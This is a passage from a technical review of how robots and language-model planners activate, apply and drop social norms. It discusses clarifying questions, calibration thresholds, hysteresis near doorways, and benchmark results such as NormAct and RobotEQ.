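A poorly calibrated model makes the robot ask too often, because the cutoff has to allow for the model's mistakes. When the model reasoned step by step before stating its confidence, the robot asked in nearly every situation in some tests. Yuan and colleagues got better results by having the model first list what the user might mean and judge the options separately for each meaning. On the cup task, people had to help during 6% of the robot's steps, counting each question as one step. The figure was 10% when people decided when to intervene, and 16% for a method that called for help whenever several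 copies of the controller disagreed about how to move.

A robot could also use conformal prediction to choose norms, with contexts as the options. If both "washroom" and "study room" remained in the set, it would ask. The agent that was unsure at the threshold had a narrow interval but no guarantee that it contained the truth, whereas conformal prediction guarantees how often the set does. This guarantee holds only on average, over situations like those used for calibration. A robot that recognises almost every ordinary room can still be right 85% of the time while missing most washrooms. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* recommends calibrating separately for decisions whose failures have more or less serious consequences. A builder could therefore calibrate separately on washrooms, with a much stricter target.

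### How often a robot may ask

With the costs above, a robot should ask whenever the chance that a room is a washroom is between 1% and 80%. If it enters 50 rooms a day, each with a 2% chance of being a washroom, it will ask 50 questions a day. People would find this annoying, so the cost of a question would rise. At a cost of 3, asking is best only when the chance is between 3% and 40%, and at a cost above about 4.8, asking is never best. The robot can avoid many questions by remembering the answers, since rooms rarely change use.

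Retraining the language model that plans a robot's actions can also reduce the number of steps on which the robot needs help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) describes one way to do this. The user sets the required probability of a correct plan, and the robot still uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, measure whether a robot's questions are worth asking with

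utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that is right 60% of the time without asking has a utility of 0.6. If it asks a question at every other step, it must be right 90% of the time for the same utility. He and colleagues simulated homes where a robot helped simulated people over several days, and tested several ways for the robot to decide when to ask. Asking generally improved the robot's help, but the policies that asked most often were not the most efficient in their use of questions. Policies trained to decide when to ask achieved high accuracy with fewer questions, partly because they asked less once they had learned a person's habits.

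The formula treats all questions as equally burdensome, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and all mistakes as equally bad. It gives no more weight to preventing a photograph in a washroom than to fetching the right mug. Their robot can also ask only a limited number of questions, after which it acts without asking. A robot that did this with norms could use up its questions on mugs in the morning and have none left for a washroom in the afternoon. A builder should reserve some questions for serious norms, or have the robot refuse when it can no longer ask.

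A robot's clarifying questions can also mislead people about what it is willing to do. Jackson and Williams (2022), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, showed 80 people a video in which someone tells a robot to steal "the cash box" from an office that has two. In one version, the robot asks whether the person means the green box or the red one. In the other, it says it cannot steal either box because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the robot ask were more likely to think it considered the theft permissible, and they rated the theft as more permissible themselves. The video with the question ended before the robot could refuse, which may have exaggerated the difference, though Jackson and Williams doubt that a later refusal would have removed it.

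One solution is for the robot to check whether each interpretation of an order is permissible and feasible before asking the person what they meant. If several are, the robot asks only about those. If only one is, the robot says it assumes the person meant that one and carries it out. If none is, it explains why it must refuse.

When the context is uncertain, the robot would have to run this check for each possible context. If all of them forbid the action, it can refuse without asking anything. If only some do, it should ask what kind of place it is in rather than ask for permission. For example, it could say, "I can't take pictures in a washroom. Is this one?" That way it asks for the missing fact without suggesting that it would take the picture even in a washroom.

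## Switching norms off when the situation changes

A person's answer to the question "Is this a washroom?" determines which norms the robot should load, but only while the robot stays in that room. The robot therefore needs rules for removing norms from its active set as well as for adding them. If it only added norms, by evening its active set would hold the norms of every place it had been that day. Removing a norm too late causes stale activation, while removing it when it still applies causes missed activation.

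### Finished intentions that people still carry out

People also sometimes fail to switch off norms that no longer apply. The best evidence comes from research on prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later, such as taking a pill after dinner. People make a commission error when they carry out an intention that is already finished or cancelled, such as taking a second pill after seeing the bottle on the table.

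In *Whoops, I Did It Again* (Scullin, Bugg and McDaniel, 2012), 145 people judged whether strings of letters were words, or rated words in a similar task, and pressed Q whenever one of two target words appeared. After four appearances, the researchers told them that the Q task was over, then later showed the target words again. Among older adults, 26% made at least one commission error by pressing Q again, compared with 10% of younger adults. Most errors occurred when the target words had a coloured background and the main task stayed the same after the announcement. In that condition, older adults pressed Q for 44% of the old target words and younger adults for 18%. In the other conditions, no group exceeded 8%. One older participant believed that the task was over, "but the habit had been formed".

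Habit can't be the whole explanation, because people also perform cancelled actions they have never practised. *Controlling Intentions* (Bugg and Scullin, 2013) compared students who had seen target words four times before being told the task was over with students who had seen none. Afterwards, 56% of the students who had never had a chance to press Q pressed it, compared with 0% of the others. In a second experiment, the figures were 46% and 0%, and 40% of students whose Q task was cancelled before it began also pressed Q. An intention seems easier to drop once a person has carried it out. The instructions may also have helped students stop, because Bugg and Scullin announced the end of the task more forcefully than in earlier studies, where some young adults had repeated an action they had already performed.

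People are more likely to carry out a cancelled intention by mistake (a commission error) when its cues are conspicuous, even if they have never acted on it before. *The role of cue salience in prospective memory commission errors* (Mello, Matos and Albuquerque, 2024) reports that, after the cancellation, 13 of 24 people who saw the cues on a coloured background made commission errors, compared with 6 of 26 who saw them on the usual black one.

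Möschl, Fischer and colleagues (2020), in *Aftereffects and Deactivation of Completed Prospective Memory Intentions*, reviewed 36 studies and concluded that people are highly unlikely to deactivate an intention immediately and completely. Most of the samples were small, and some studies found no commission errors, in which people act on an intention after it has ended. An intention such as pressing Q is also not a social norm. If people deactivate norms in a similar way, they should have more trouble dropping a norm when their surroundings stay the same, as when a librarian announces that quiet hour is over, than when they leave the library.

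A program can delete an item completely, so a robot need not share this weakness. But if the robot retrieves norms by spreading activation, a norm removed from the active set may return as soon as its cue reappears. Möschl and colleagues discuss the idea that carrying out an intention attaches a "stop tag" to the link between cue and action. A robot could likewise mark the norm of keeping quiet as finished for the day, and reject it if seeing the shelves activates it again.

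### Recomputing the active set

A robot doesn't need separate rules for removing norms if it discards its set of active norms at every step and builds a new one from the norms whose conditions hold now. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) defines a norm as relevant when the present situation satisfies its condition. *Modelling Legal Contracts as Processes* similarly treats an obligation as discharged unless the description of the new state repeats it.

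Under this rule, no norm stays active after its conditions stop holding, as long as the robot's information is correct. But the robot has to keep checking those conditions, and a brief gap in its perception switches off a norm that still applies. If a passenger on a bus blocks the robot's view of an elderly person, the robot's duty to give up its seat disappears until the passenger moves.

*Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, by Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, reduces the checking by having an agent consider a norm only when its plan reaches a decision that the norm affects. In the paper's example, the agent is a commuter on a train where passengers must not make phone calls. Before making a call, the agent decides whether to comply. But if it started the call on the platform and boarded while still talking, the design as described would not make it check again.

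### Explicit end conditions

Some duties outlast the situation that created them. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021) gives the example of Milan's limited-traffic zone, where anyone who enters between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. has to pay 6 euros within 24 hours. A robot car that recomputed its norms from its current location alone would drop the duty to pay as soon as it left the zone.

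In *Towards a Formalisation of Electronic Contracting Environments*, Oren, Panagiotidi and colleagues solve this by giving each norm separate activation and expiration conditions. Each time the activation condition becomes true, the system creates a copy of the norm, which stays in force until its expiration condition holds, even if the activation condition no longer does. So two trips into the zone would create two debts. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents* (2017) also treats each occasion separately and counts the deadline from the end of the action that triggered the norm.

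The designer has to write two conditions for every norm, and the robot has to keep track of every copy. The end condition can also be wrong. If the Milan debt expired after 24 hours, a driver could escape it by waiting. Systems for contracts handle such cases with a further norm that takes effect when the first is violated. In an example from Oren and colleagues, anyone who parks illegally must pay a fine. The second norm depends on detecting the violation, and *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018) states that only an active norm can be violated. A system that ended the debt a minute before the deadline would therefore never detect that the driver had failed to pay.

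### Inertia until an event

The event calculus, a logic for reasoning about change, ends norms by events. Some events initiate a fact, others terminate it, and in between it persists by inertia:

holds(N, t+1) if initiated(N, t), or if holds(N, t) and not terminated(N, t)

If a norm ends when a particular event occurs, the robot has nothing to update until then, but it has only one chance to detect the event. For example, a robot that whispers until it detects itself leaving the library may keep whispering indefinitely if somebody carries it out while it is powered off. If the norm instead ends whenever the robot is outside the library, the robot can check its location at any time.

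Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, apply inertia to obligations in a closely related logic. An obligation persists until an action brings about the required state. In their example, unlocking a door obliges the agent to get it locked again, and walking away does not cancel that obligation. Locking the door ends it and creates a new obligation to notify the manager.

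The same rule would work badly for silence. It ends an obligation once the required state is reached, so a robot obliged to be quiet in a library would be free to talk after a single quiet step. A robot that talked the whole time it was there would still be obliged to be quiet after it left. An obligation can end once it is met if it requires a single act, but one that requires ongoing behavior needs to last until the situation ends and then stop.

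### Gradual decay

With decay, a norm's activation falls over time unless a cue renews it, much like base-level activation in ACT-R, and the robot drops the norm when activation falls below a threshold. This requires no end conditions or terminating events. If a cue sets activation to 1, activation halves every 10 minutes, and the threshold is 0.25, the norm lasts 20 minutes after its last cue. A robot that leaves a library therefore whispers in the street for up to 20 minutes, while one that spends half an hour repairing a lamp in a corner of the reading room with no cues starts talking normally before it finishes. Faster decay shortens the whispering in the street but makes the robot drop the norm sooner in the corner.

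*Probabilistic Event Calculus for Event Recognition* (2012) lets a designer weaken inertia, the rule that states persist, so that a state's probability decays over time. The probability that two people are having a meeting, for example, then drops towards zero even if no event ends the meeting. Weakening the opposite rule, that a state which does not hold continues not to hold, makes the probability rise without any event, sometimes above 50%. A robot that handled norms this way could conclude that a ban applies even though no event had started it.

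Letting a norm's activation decay over time takes little computation, and it probably works best as a trigger for checking the situation again. When the activation of the quiet norm gets low, the robot could look for shelves and readers before it renews or drops the norm.

### A flickering doorway

All four mechanisms depend on the robot's estimate of its surroundings, which can change from second to second near a door. Suppose a robot is talking to a visitor as they walk out of a library into a corridor. Once a second, its classifier estimates the probability that it is still in the library. The table uses invented readings to compare a robot that switches norms at 50% with one that drops the library norms below 30% and reloads them only above 70%.

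| Second | Probability of library | Norms with one threshold | Norms with two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | Library | Library |
| 1 | 56% | Library | Library |
| 2 | 46% | Corridor | Library |
| 3 | 57% | Library | Library |
| 4 | 44% | Corridor | Library |
| 5 | 53% | Library | Library |
| 6 | 41% | Corridor | Library |
| 7 | 33% | Corridor | Library |
| 8 | 24% | Corridor | Corridor |

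With one threshold, the robot switches five times and alternates between whispering and normal speech in the middle of a sentence, whereas with two it switches only once. Engineers call this use of two thresholds hysteresis. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 works the same way, which keeps the heating from repeatedly switching on and off around 20.

Hysteresis delays the change. The robot with one threshold settles on the corridor norms at second 6, and the robot with two thresholds switches at second 8. Two seconds of needless whispering hardly matter, but when the robot enters the library, the same rule would let it talk at full volume among the readers until it was more than 70% sure it was in the library. A builder could instead load the quiet norm at 40% and drop it at 20%, so that most of the delay comes when the robot leaves. For the ban on taking pictures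 in a washroom, both thresholds should be far lower. With the penalties used earlier and nobody to ask, refusing was better than photographing once the probability of being in a washroom exceeded about 4.8%, so the robot might load the ban at 5% and drop it at 1%.

Between the two thresholds, the robot's norms depend on where it came from. Two identical robots in the doorway, both with an estimate of 50%, would behave differently if one had come from the library and the other from the corridor. Hysteresis can also keep a norm active for too long. If the corridor has a glass wall facing the bookshelves, the estimate may stay at 35% along the corridor's whole length, and a robot with the thresholds in the table would keep whispering until it turned the corner. A time limit on such unclear estimates could make the robot look for better evidence.

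### The washroom constraint

A robot can also get a norm wrong because a fact in the norm's formula never ends. With the washroom ban filled in, the planning constraint of Jackson and colleagues reads

∀k, ¬(in(washroom)⟨k⟩ ∧ did-takepicture⟨k⟩)

Their system automatically records every action the robot has done. It records taking a picture as "did-takepicture", and they describe no action that makes this record false again. Suppose the robot plans to photograph the corridor and then take soap into the washroom.

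| Step | Place | did-takepicture | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Corridor | False | Satisfied |
| 1 | Corridor | True | Satisfied |
| 2 | Washroom | True | Violated |

The planner would reject this plan even though the robot would not photograph anyone in the washroom. The robot could not enter the washroom at all as long as the record stayed true.

This analysis of the published formula assumes that "did-takepicture" stays true until an action makes it false. Facts normally behave this way within a single plan in the planning language that Jackson and colleagues use. But the robot sends the planner new initial conditions for each goal, and Jackson and colleagues do not say whether these conditions include earlier pictures. If the conditions leave them out, the robot can enter the washroom under a later plan. If the conditions include them and the robot is already in the washroom,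 the constraint fails at step 0, so the planner cannot find any valid plan, even one for leaving. Their test could not reveal the problem because the robot never took a picture.

A builder could fix the formula by replacing "did-takepicture" with "takepicture", which is true only at the step where the robot takes a picture. Jackson and colleagues' general definition already allows a norm to forbid an action as well as a state. Another solution is to record where the robot took each picture and forbid only those taken in the washroom.

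### Norms that end at the door and norms that travel

If the robot did photograph someone in the washroom, it should not show the picture to anyone in the lab afterwards. The ban on sharing that picture still applies after the robot leaves the washroom, even though the ban on taking pictures there no longer does.

Whether a norm should end when the robot leaves a place depends on whom the norm protects and from what. Keeping quiet in a library protects the people reading there, so that norm can end when the robot leaves. But if a visitor mentions an illness while asking for a medical book, the robot has to keep this to itself wherever it goes, even a year later, because confidentiality protects the visitor. A context-first robot that replaced all its active norms when it left the library would drop the confidentiality norm along with the quiet norm.

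| Norm | Begins when | Ends when | Suitable mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep your voice down | The robot enters the library | It leaves | Recomputing, with two thresholds |
| Pay the traffic charge | The car enters the zone | Someone pays | Explicit end condition |
| Lock the door again | The robot unlocks it | Someone locks it | Inertia, with a check of the door |
| Keep a confidence | The visitor shares it | The visitor agrees to its release | A link to the information itself |

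A norm that still applies when the situation changes does not have to stay in the active set all the time. If a robot has been told in confidence about a visitor's illness, it can store the duty of confidentiality with that fact and retrieve both whenever it is about to mention the visitor's health. Letting the norm decay over time would be a poor choice here, because the robot could lose the norm while it still remembered the illness. A builder who wants the robot to forget old confidences should make it delete the information before the norm.

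## Vision-language models as norm selectors

A robot can also work without a norm store. For example, Leibo and colleagues would tell a cleaning robot to act as a human janitor. The planner in such a robot is a vision-language model, an AI system that takes in pictures and text and writes text. Any information in the model about queues or private rooms comes from its training data.

### How the model plans

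In *NormAct*, a benchmark of unstated norms, the model receives a picture from the robot's viewpoint and a copy with the objects numbered. The prompt also contains a goal and a list of 18 possible actions, such as taking an object, speaking to someone, opening a door and waiting. The model writes a sequence of actions with a brief reason for each. The simulator carries out the actions and returns a new picture, and the model can then plan again. This continues until the model judges the task finished or reaches the limit of three rounds.

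Such a planner has no set of active norms to log, and its explanations are a poor substitute because its actions can violate a norm that the explanations mention. The researchers therefore scored only the actions.

A builder can still influence the selection by adding text to the prompt, such as a reminder, the rule itself, a description of the scene, or a hint from another model. A search program can also retrieve a few norms from a large collection and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The robot then has a norm store again, but the model selects which of the retrieved norms matter.

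### Reaching the goal and breaking the norm

*NormAct* consists of 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. In each scene, the robot can reach its goal with or without breaking an unstated norm. For example, it can get to a bin across the road by using the crosswalk or by walking straight through the traffic lanes. The researchers checked that every scene has at least one solution that reaches the goal and follows the norm.

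GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each planned for every scene, for a total of 1,650 trials per prompt type. With no hint, they reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, followed the norm in 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%. The most common outcome, in 779 trials, was reaching the goal but breaking the norm.

The researchers then added either a category hint, such as "Please follow traffic rules", or the specific rule. The table shows how often the planners followed the norm in some of the tasks.

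| Norm | No hint | Category hint | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the dish after eating | 0% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Put the mop back | 0% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
| Stay out of a private bedroom | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Speak to a person who is in the way | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Wait in the queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| Use the crosswalk | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |
| Don't interrupt a conversation | 68.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% |
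| All eleven tasks | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |

The planners had different problems in different situations, which the averages do not show. A category hint was nearly enough to make them speak to a person blocking their path, so they evidently knew that norm and could act on it. At the road, stating the rule made almost no difference, so the difficulty must have been in finding the crosswalk or turning the rule into a route.

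The two zeros are partly due to the test's design. A scene ends as soon as the planner decides it has finished, and a robot whose only goal was to eat some bread has finished once it has eaten. A person who washed the bowl ten minutes later would also fail.

A robot can also score well on some norms by doing very little. One that never picks anything up respects other people's belongings but fails to bring its owner a drink. A safer measure counts only the trials in which the planner reached the goal and followed the norm. On that measure, the category hint raised success from 20.3% to 34.5%, and the rule raised it to 50.6%. For the norm on interrupting conversations, however, stating the rule in the prompt lowered success from 56.0% to 42.7%, presumably because some planners stopped asking anyone for directions.

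GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, sorted the failures by cause. It labeled 47.3% of all trials without a hint as failures to infer the norm, compared with 12.5% of trials in which the prompt stated the rule. Failures to balance the goal against the norm rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. These labels are rough, because a planner that has just read the rule has nothing left to infer, so the 12.5% must include planners that ignored it. A human reviewer agreed with 97 of 120 labels, but could see the model's answer while checking.

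### Six prompts for one planner

To find out what kind of help works best, the researchers tried three more prompts on Gemini 3 Pro alone.

| Text added to the prompt | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five norms retrieved from NormBank | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Category hint | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Hint from a small trained model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
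| Description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

A program made a search query from the task, the visible objects and the place, and used it to pick 500 candidate norms from the NormBank collection. A second program chose the best five. These norms improved compliance in a net of only about 16 of the 550 scenes.

People wrote the descriptions of relevant facts. For the road, the description mentions a marked crossing between the robot and its destination, but doesn't say that the robot should use it. These descriptions more than tripled compliance. *NormAct* concludes that planners have more trouble identifying the relevant visual evidence than accessing general knowledge of norms.

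### Is noticing the evidence the bottleneck?

The people who wrote the descriptions knew which norm each scene was meant to test. A kitchen contains dozens of facts, so a description that mentions only the running tap gives the planner most of what it needs. Some descriptions go further. The private bedroom description includes an instruction to consider whether to enter although the door is open, which practically states the norm. The mop description mentions that the mop has a storage place and will be out of it after use. In these cases, the writers had already done much of the selecting, so the 67.1% doesn't show how well Gemini would do with better vision alone. A fairer test would use descriptions by people who had not been told the norm, or descriptions that also listed irrelevant facts.

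The retrieval result is also hard to interpret, because nobody checked how often the right norm was among the five. The search may have missed it, or Gemini may have failed to apply it. Stating the rule amounts to perfect retrieval, and Gemini complied slightly more often with the rule than with the description. So the right outside knowledge of norms can help a great deal, but the experiment shows that this search of this collection was not much use.

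The category hint is more direct evidence against the conclusion. "Please follow traffic rules" gives the planner no new facts about the scene, yet hints like it doubled Gemini's compliance. In those additional scenes, Gemini must have been able to find the evidence once given the hint. Counting only trials that also reached the goal, the description raised compliance by 31 percentage points and the category hint raised it by 24. Without a hint, Gemini often seems to have planned only for the task and not taken social norms into account.

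This doesn't answer the question either, because people who knew the norm chose the category too. Before a robot enters an unknown room, no one can tell it whether to think about traffic or about saving water. It could be given a fixed reminder to follow whatever norms apply, but *NormAct* doesn't test this.

The hints from the small model, NormPredictor, come closer to something a robot could use, because no person has to look at the scene first. NormPredictor was trained on 1,100 artificial pictures, each paired with a description of the evidence and the norm, and it named the right norm in 67.3% of the test scenes. The training pictures differed from the test pictures but covered the same eleven tasks, so the model had only eleven norms to choose from, and nobody has shown that it can recognise others. When it was given only the goal and no picture, its hints still raised Gemini's compliance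 from 21.6% to 36.7%, presumably because it could guess from a goal like "wash your hands" that the norm was about the tap. The picture did matter, though, because hints made without it often got in the way of the task. With those hints, Gemini reached the goal while following the norm in just 15.8% of scenes, less than with no hint.

Gemini didn't always succeed when a hint named the right norm. In the private bedroom scenes, 94% of the small model's hints were right, but Gemini succeeded in only 16% of the scenes.

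All of this evidence comes from clean, computer-generated rooms. The 550 situations are 50 variations of each of eleven tasks, so they are evidence about eleven norms more than about 550 separate situations. A real kitchen is more cluttered and worse lit than the simulator, so noticing might be a bigger problem there.

### An earlier test that blamed reasoning

A year earlier, results from another benchmark had suggested that reasoning was the main problem. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and staying safe by keeping away conflicts with the norm of helping. The model has to choose the best of five actions and the best of five justifications.

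The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right in 53.7% of cases, compared with 92.4% for people. Without the video it scored 22.1%, slightly worse than always giving the same answer. Rezaei and colleagues examined the models' reasoning on 100 questions. They attributed more than 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms, where the models misjudged what was acceptable or which norm should come first, and less than 25% to misperceiving the video.

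The two benchmarks seem to contradict each other because they classify some errors differently. Suppose a planner sees a running tap but doesn't realise that it matters. *NormAct* treats this as a failure to identify the relevant evidence, whereas Rezaei and colleagues would count it as a failure of norm reasoning, since the model saw the tap. By its own labels, *NormAct* agrees with the earlier result. Failing to infer the norm was the largest cause of failure without a hint, and mistakes about objects and people account for at most 25.6% of trials, a share that also includes failures to turn a known norm into action.

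Rezaei and colleagues also ran a test close to the missing one with neutral descriptions. They replaced the video with a detailed text that an AI model had written without selecting facts for a particular norm. GPT-4o's score fell from 39.8% with the video to 21.0% with the text. Putting a scene into words apparently doesn't help in itself, which supports the suspicion that the descriptions in *NormAct* worked because their writers knew what to mention. However, the model that wrote the texts was fairly weak and probably left out details that mattered.

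Given the same texts, o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 41.5%, about twice as high as GPT-4o. The difference must therefore come from how the models processed the texts.

An engineer could distinguish errors in perception from errors in norm selection by questioning the planner after each failure. If the planner correctly answers that a tap is running, it detected the evidence. If it also answers that a running tap should be turned off, it had the norm too, but failed to apply it to the tap while planning.

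### Knowing a norm and applying it

Models are far better at answering questions about norms than at following them unprompted. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) gave five models 30 short stories, both as text and as comic strips, about five familiar norms, such as keeping one's place in a line and offering a seat to an elderly person. The models had to identify the norm, whether someone broke it and whether anybody objected. They answered 95.3% of the questions correctly for the texts and 83.6% for the comic strips. By contrast, the planners in *NormAct* waited in the queue in 9.3% of trials and gave priority to an elder in 7.3% when they received no hint.

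The comparison is loose because the models were different and a story in which a bystander scolds someone makes the norm hard to miss. More importantly, asking the model "What is the norm?" reveals that there is one, whereas someone whose phone rings in a library has to notice that without being asked.

*RobotEQ* (Fang, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the planners from *NormAct*, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, by showing them pictures from a robot's viewpoint and asking whether a proposed action was proper. On a score that gives equal weight to proper and improper actions, both models reached about 71%, compared with about 90% for people and roughly 50% for guessing. These models make many mistakes even when asked to judge an action, so some of the failures in *NormAct* may be misjudgements rather than lapses of attention.

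The models approved some inappropriate actions and rejected some appropriate ones. GPT-5.5, the best model in the test, approved of ordering a child away from dangerous drugs when a gentler approach was appropriate. It also rejected stepping outside and closing the door when a man was changing his clothes.

More recent models do better at this kind of judgement. *RobotEQ-Video* (Che, Lian et al., 2026) tests models on short videos and makes the choices harder by including actions that would suit the scene only if one or two features of its description were changed. A model that recognises only the general type of place should wrongly accept these actions. The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, averaged 79.5% over several measures, compared with 86.9% for people. The test covers only the clearer cases, because the researchers removed actions on which their annotators disagreed.

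### When added norms help

Fang and colleagues also tested retrieval from expert-reviewed documents on social norms. The documents raised the score of Doubao, one of the weaker models, from 60.3% to 69.2%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at about 72%. General advice on manners apparently adds little to what a strong model has already learned, which may also be why the norms from NormBank helped Gemini so little.

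Retrieval can help more if it finds examples that resemble the scene. Rezaei and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the video, looked up the five most similar situations among their other questions, and added the norms from those situations to the prompt. GPT-4o's score rose from 39.8% to 49.2%, whereas randomly chosen examples raised it only to 41.3%. On eleven questions about videos of robots, it went from one correct answer to five. The examples and most of the test questions came from the same benchmark, so the improvement should be smaller for a robot in a new kind of place.

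Reminding a model of norms can also do harm. In *LoSoNA* (2026), a test of how well models fit in with the local norms of a group chat, a "norm-informed" prompt corrected 18 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 24 wrong replies and spoiled none of its good ones. For GPT-5.5, it corrected 3 of 25 wrong replies and spoiled 3 of 13 good ones. *LoSoNA* used Gemini models to filter the test items and judge the replies, which may have exaggerated Gemini's gain. Even so, a prompt that helps one model may not help another.

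A simple option is to have the planner list the norms it associates with the scene, as participants did in the listing task, before it plans. This would need no second model, and the list would give engineers a rough record of the active set. None of these benchmarks tested this approach on a robot's planner.

### House rules and norms that a model can't know

Training data can teach a model that people queue, but not that a particular family keeps the blue towel for guests. Somebody has to tell the robot the household's rules, for instance by putting them all in its prompt.

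The newest models are fairly good at picking out the rule that matters. Kim and colleagues put a family's rules for the Korean Lunar New Year into the prompt of a simulated household robot, along with an instruction to behave like a considerate member of the household. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and three other recent models succeeded in 77% to 87% of the episodes, while GPT-4o, from 2024, succeeded in 37%. One rule was that nobody eats seaweed soup before an exam. A resident asked for something filling before an exam without mentioning soup, and the robot avoided it in all eight runs the researchers describe. Four of those runs still failed because the resident never got the rice cakes that the task required.

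Some models also noticed problems that nobody had asked about. In another episode, a resident says he has his towel and is going to wash, but he is holding the guest towel. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 pointed this out, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol replied "All right, Arthur." The tasks in these simulated homes differ from those in *NormAct*, so the higher scores can't be credited to better models alone. Nobody appears to have published *NormAct* results for the newest models, and its 24.7% figure may well be out of date.

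Retrieving facts about the household also helped. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner and compared a prompt containing the full text of all earlier scenes with a memory from which the robot could fetch ten facts at a time. The memory raised the average success rate from 67.0% to 77.4%. Unlike the general norms from NormBank, these facts were not available to the model from any other source.

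Models do much worse when they have to infer the local norms than when someone states them. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed models in small simulated communities with arbitrary rules, such as using a particular exit door or queuing in a zigzag. Each model had 200 steps to infer the rule from what others did and from a red cross that appeared over anyone who broke it. Afterwards, the best model completed its tasks without a violation in 55.3% of tests. The models sometimes corrected themselves after getting a cross, but they learned little from watching others get one. A robot that learned this way would have to break many of a household's unwritten rules before it learned them.

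## Missed, spurious and stale norms in robot behaviour

When a robot breaks a house rule, the family usually can't tell whether the robot never learned the rule, failed to retrieve it or gave something else priority. Teaching the rule again is the right fix only in the first case, so an engineer needs a way to tell the three apart.

### Three errors

An engineer can judge a robot's active set by comparing it with the norms that apply. A missed activation is a norm that applies but does not become active. A spurious activation is a norm that becomes active in a situation where it does not apply. A stale activation is a norm that was rightly active but stays active after its situation has ended.

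The first definition is more useful if it counts only the missing norms that would have changed what the robot did next. Read literally, it means that every robot constantly misses norms, because most applicable norms, such as the ban on starting fires, have no bearing on what the robot is doing.

A single mistake about the context usually produces both misses and spurious activations. Suppose a hospital robot works in a waiting room and on a ward, and should let staff pass first in both. In the waiting room it should also greet people who come in and call out the next patient's name. On the ward it should also keep its voice down and stay clear of the beds. If it takes the ward for a waiting room, it misses the norms about its voice and the beds, and wrongly activates the norms of greeting people and calling out names. It still lets staff pass first, so a nurse who sees only that behaviour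 will not notice the mistake.

The robot might equally have recognised the ward but not yet dropped the norms of the waiting room it came from. In either case, it would call out a name beside sleeping patients. To tell a stale norm from a spurious one, an engineer would have to check whether the norm became active before or after the robot entered the ward.

### Finding the cause

Suppose a delivery robot rolls under the tape around a crime scene. A bystander's video would look much the same for each of five possible causes. The robot may have no norm about police tape. It may not have detected the tape, which is thin and moves in the wind. It may have detected the tape but not retrieved the norm, or retrieved the norm but given more weight to a late delivery. Or it may have planned to stop but braked too slowly.

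| Error | Inside the robot | What an observer sees | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed activation | It has the norm and the facts but does not retrieve the norm | It breaks the norm | It can name the norm when asked, and obeys once someone states it |
| Spurious activation | It retrieves a norm whose conditions do not hold | It refuses, or does something uncalled for | It acts normally once someone says that the norm does not apply here |
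| Stale activation | It has not dropped a norm from an earlier situation | It acts as if it were still in that situation | The error disappears if it starts afresh in the same place |
| Ignorance of the norm | It has no such norm | It breaks the norm | It cannot name the norm when asked, but obeys once someone states it |
| Faulty perception | It has a false picture of the scene | It breaks the norm or follows the wrong one | It describes the scene wrongly, and obeys once someone corrects the fact |
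| Lost conflict | The norm is active, but another norm or goal outweighs it | It breaks the norm, perhaps after starting to obey | It obeys once someone removes the rival norm or goal |
| Faulty execution | Its plan follows the norm, but its movements do not follow the plan | It tries to comply and fails | The plan in its log is correct |

The easiest test is to tell the robot the rule, "do not cross police tape", and run the same scene again. If the robot now stops, the norm was probably not active before. The robot may not have known the norm, or it may have known the norm but failed to activate it, so the engineer should also ask the robot what it ought to do at police tape. It is best to ask a separate copy of the robot's software, because the question itself could activate the norm.

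If the robot still rolls through after hearing the rule, the engineer can try telling it that there is tape ahead, without mentioning the rule. If the robot then stops, this suggests that it knew the norm but didn't know the tape was there. The test isn't conclusive, because pointing out a fact also hints at which norm matters, as the hand-written scene descriptions in *NormAct* do.

The rule probe can mislead because stating a rule also tells the robot to follow it, which may be enough to make the norm outweigh a goal that had previously outweighed it. An engineer who suspects this can leave any mention of the tape out of the instructions and remove the delivery deadline instead. If the robot then stops, the deadline had been outweighing the norm. Planners built on language models also vary from run to run, so a single changed run proves little, as does an increase from six stops in ten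 runs without the rule to seven in ten with it.

### Setting the threshold

A robot's threshold for activating norms affects both how many applicable norms it misses and how many it activates wrongly. Suppose the robot stores 200 norms, and 20 of them apply in the present situation and bear on its next action. The counts in the table are invented.

| Threshold | Applicable norms active | Missed | Spurious | Size of active set |
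|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Medium | 16 | 4 | 13 | 29 |
| Low | 19 | 1 | 46 | 65 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium removes six misses and adds 11 spurious norms. Lowering it again removes only three more misses and adds 33 spurious norms, because the robot has already selected most of the applicable norms.

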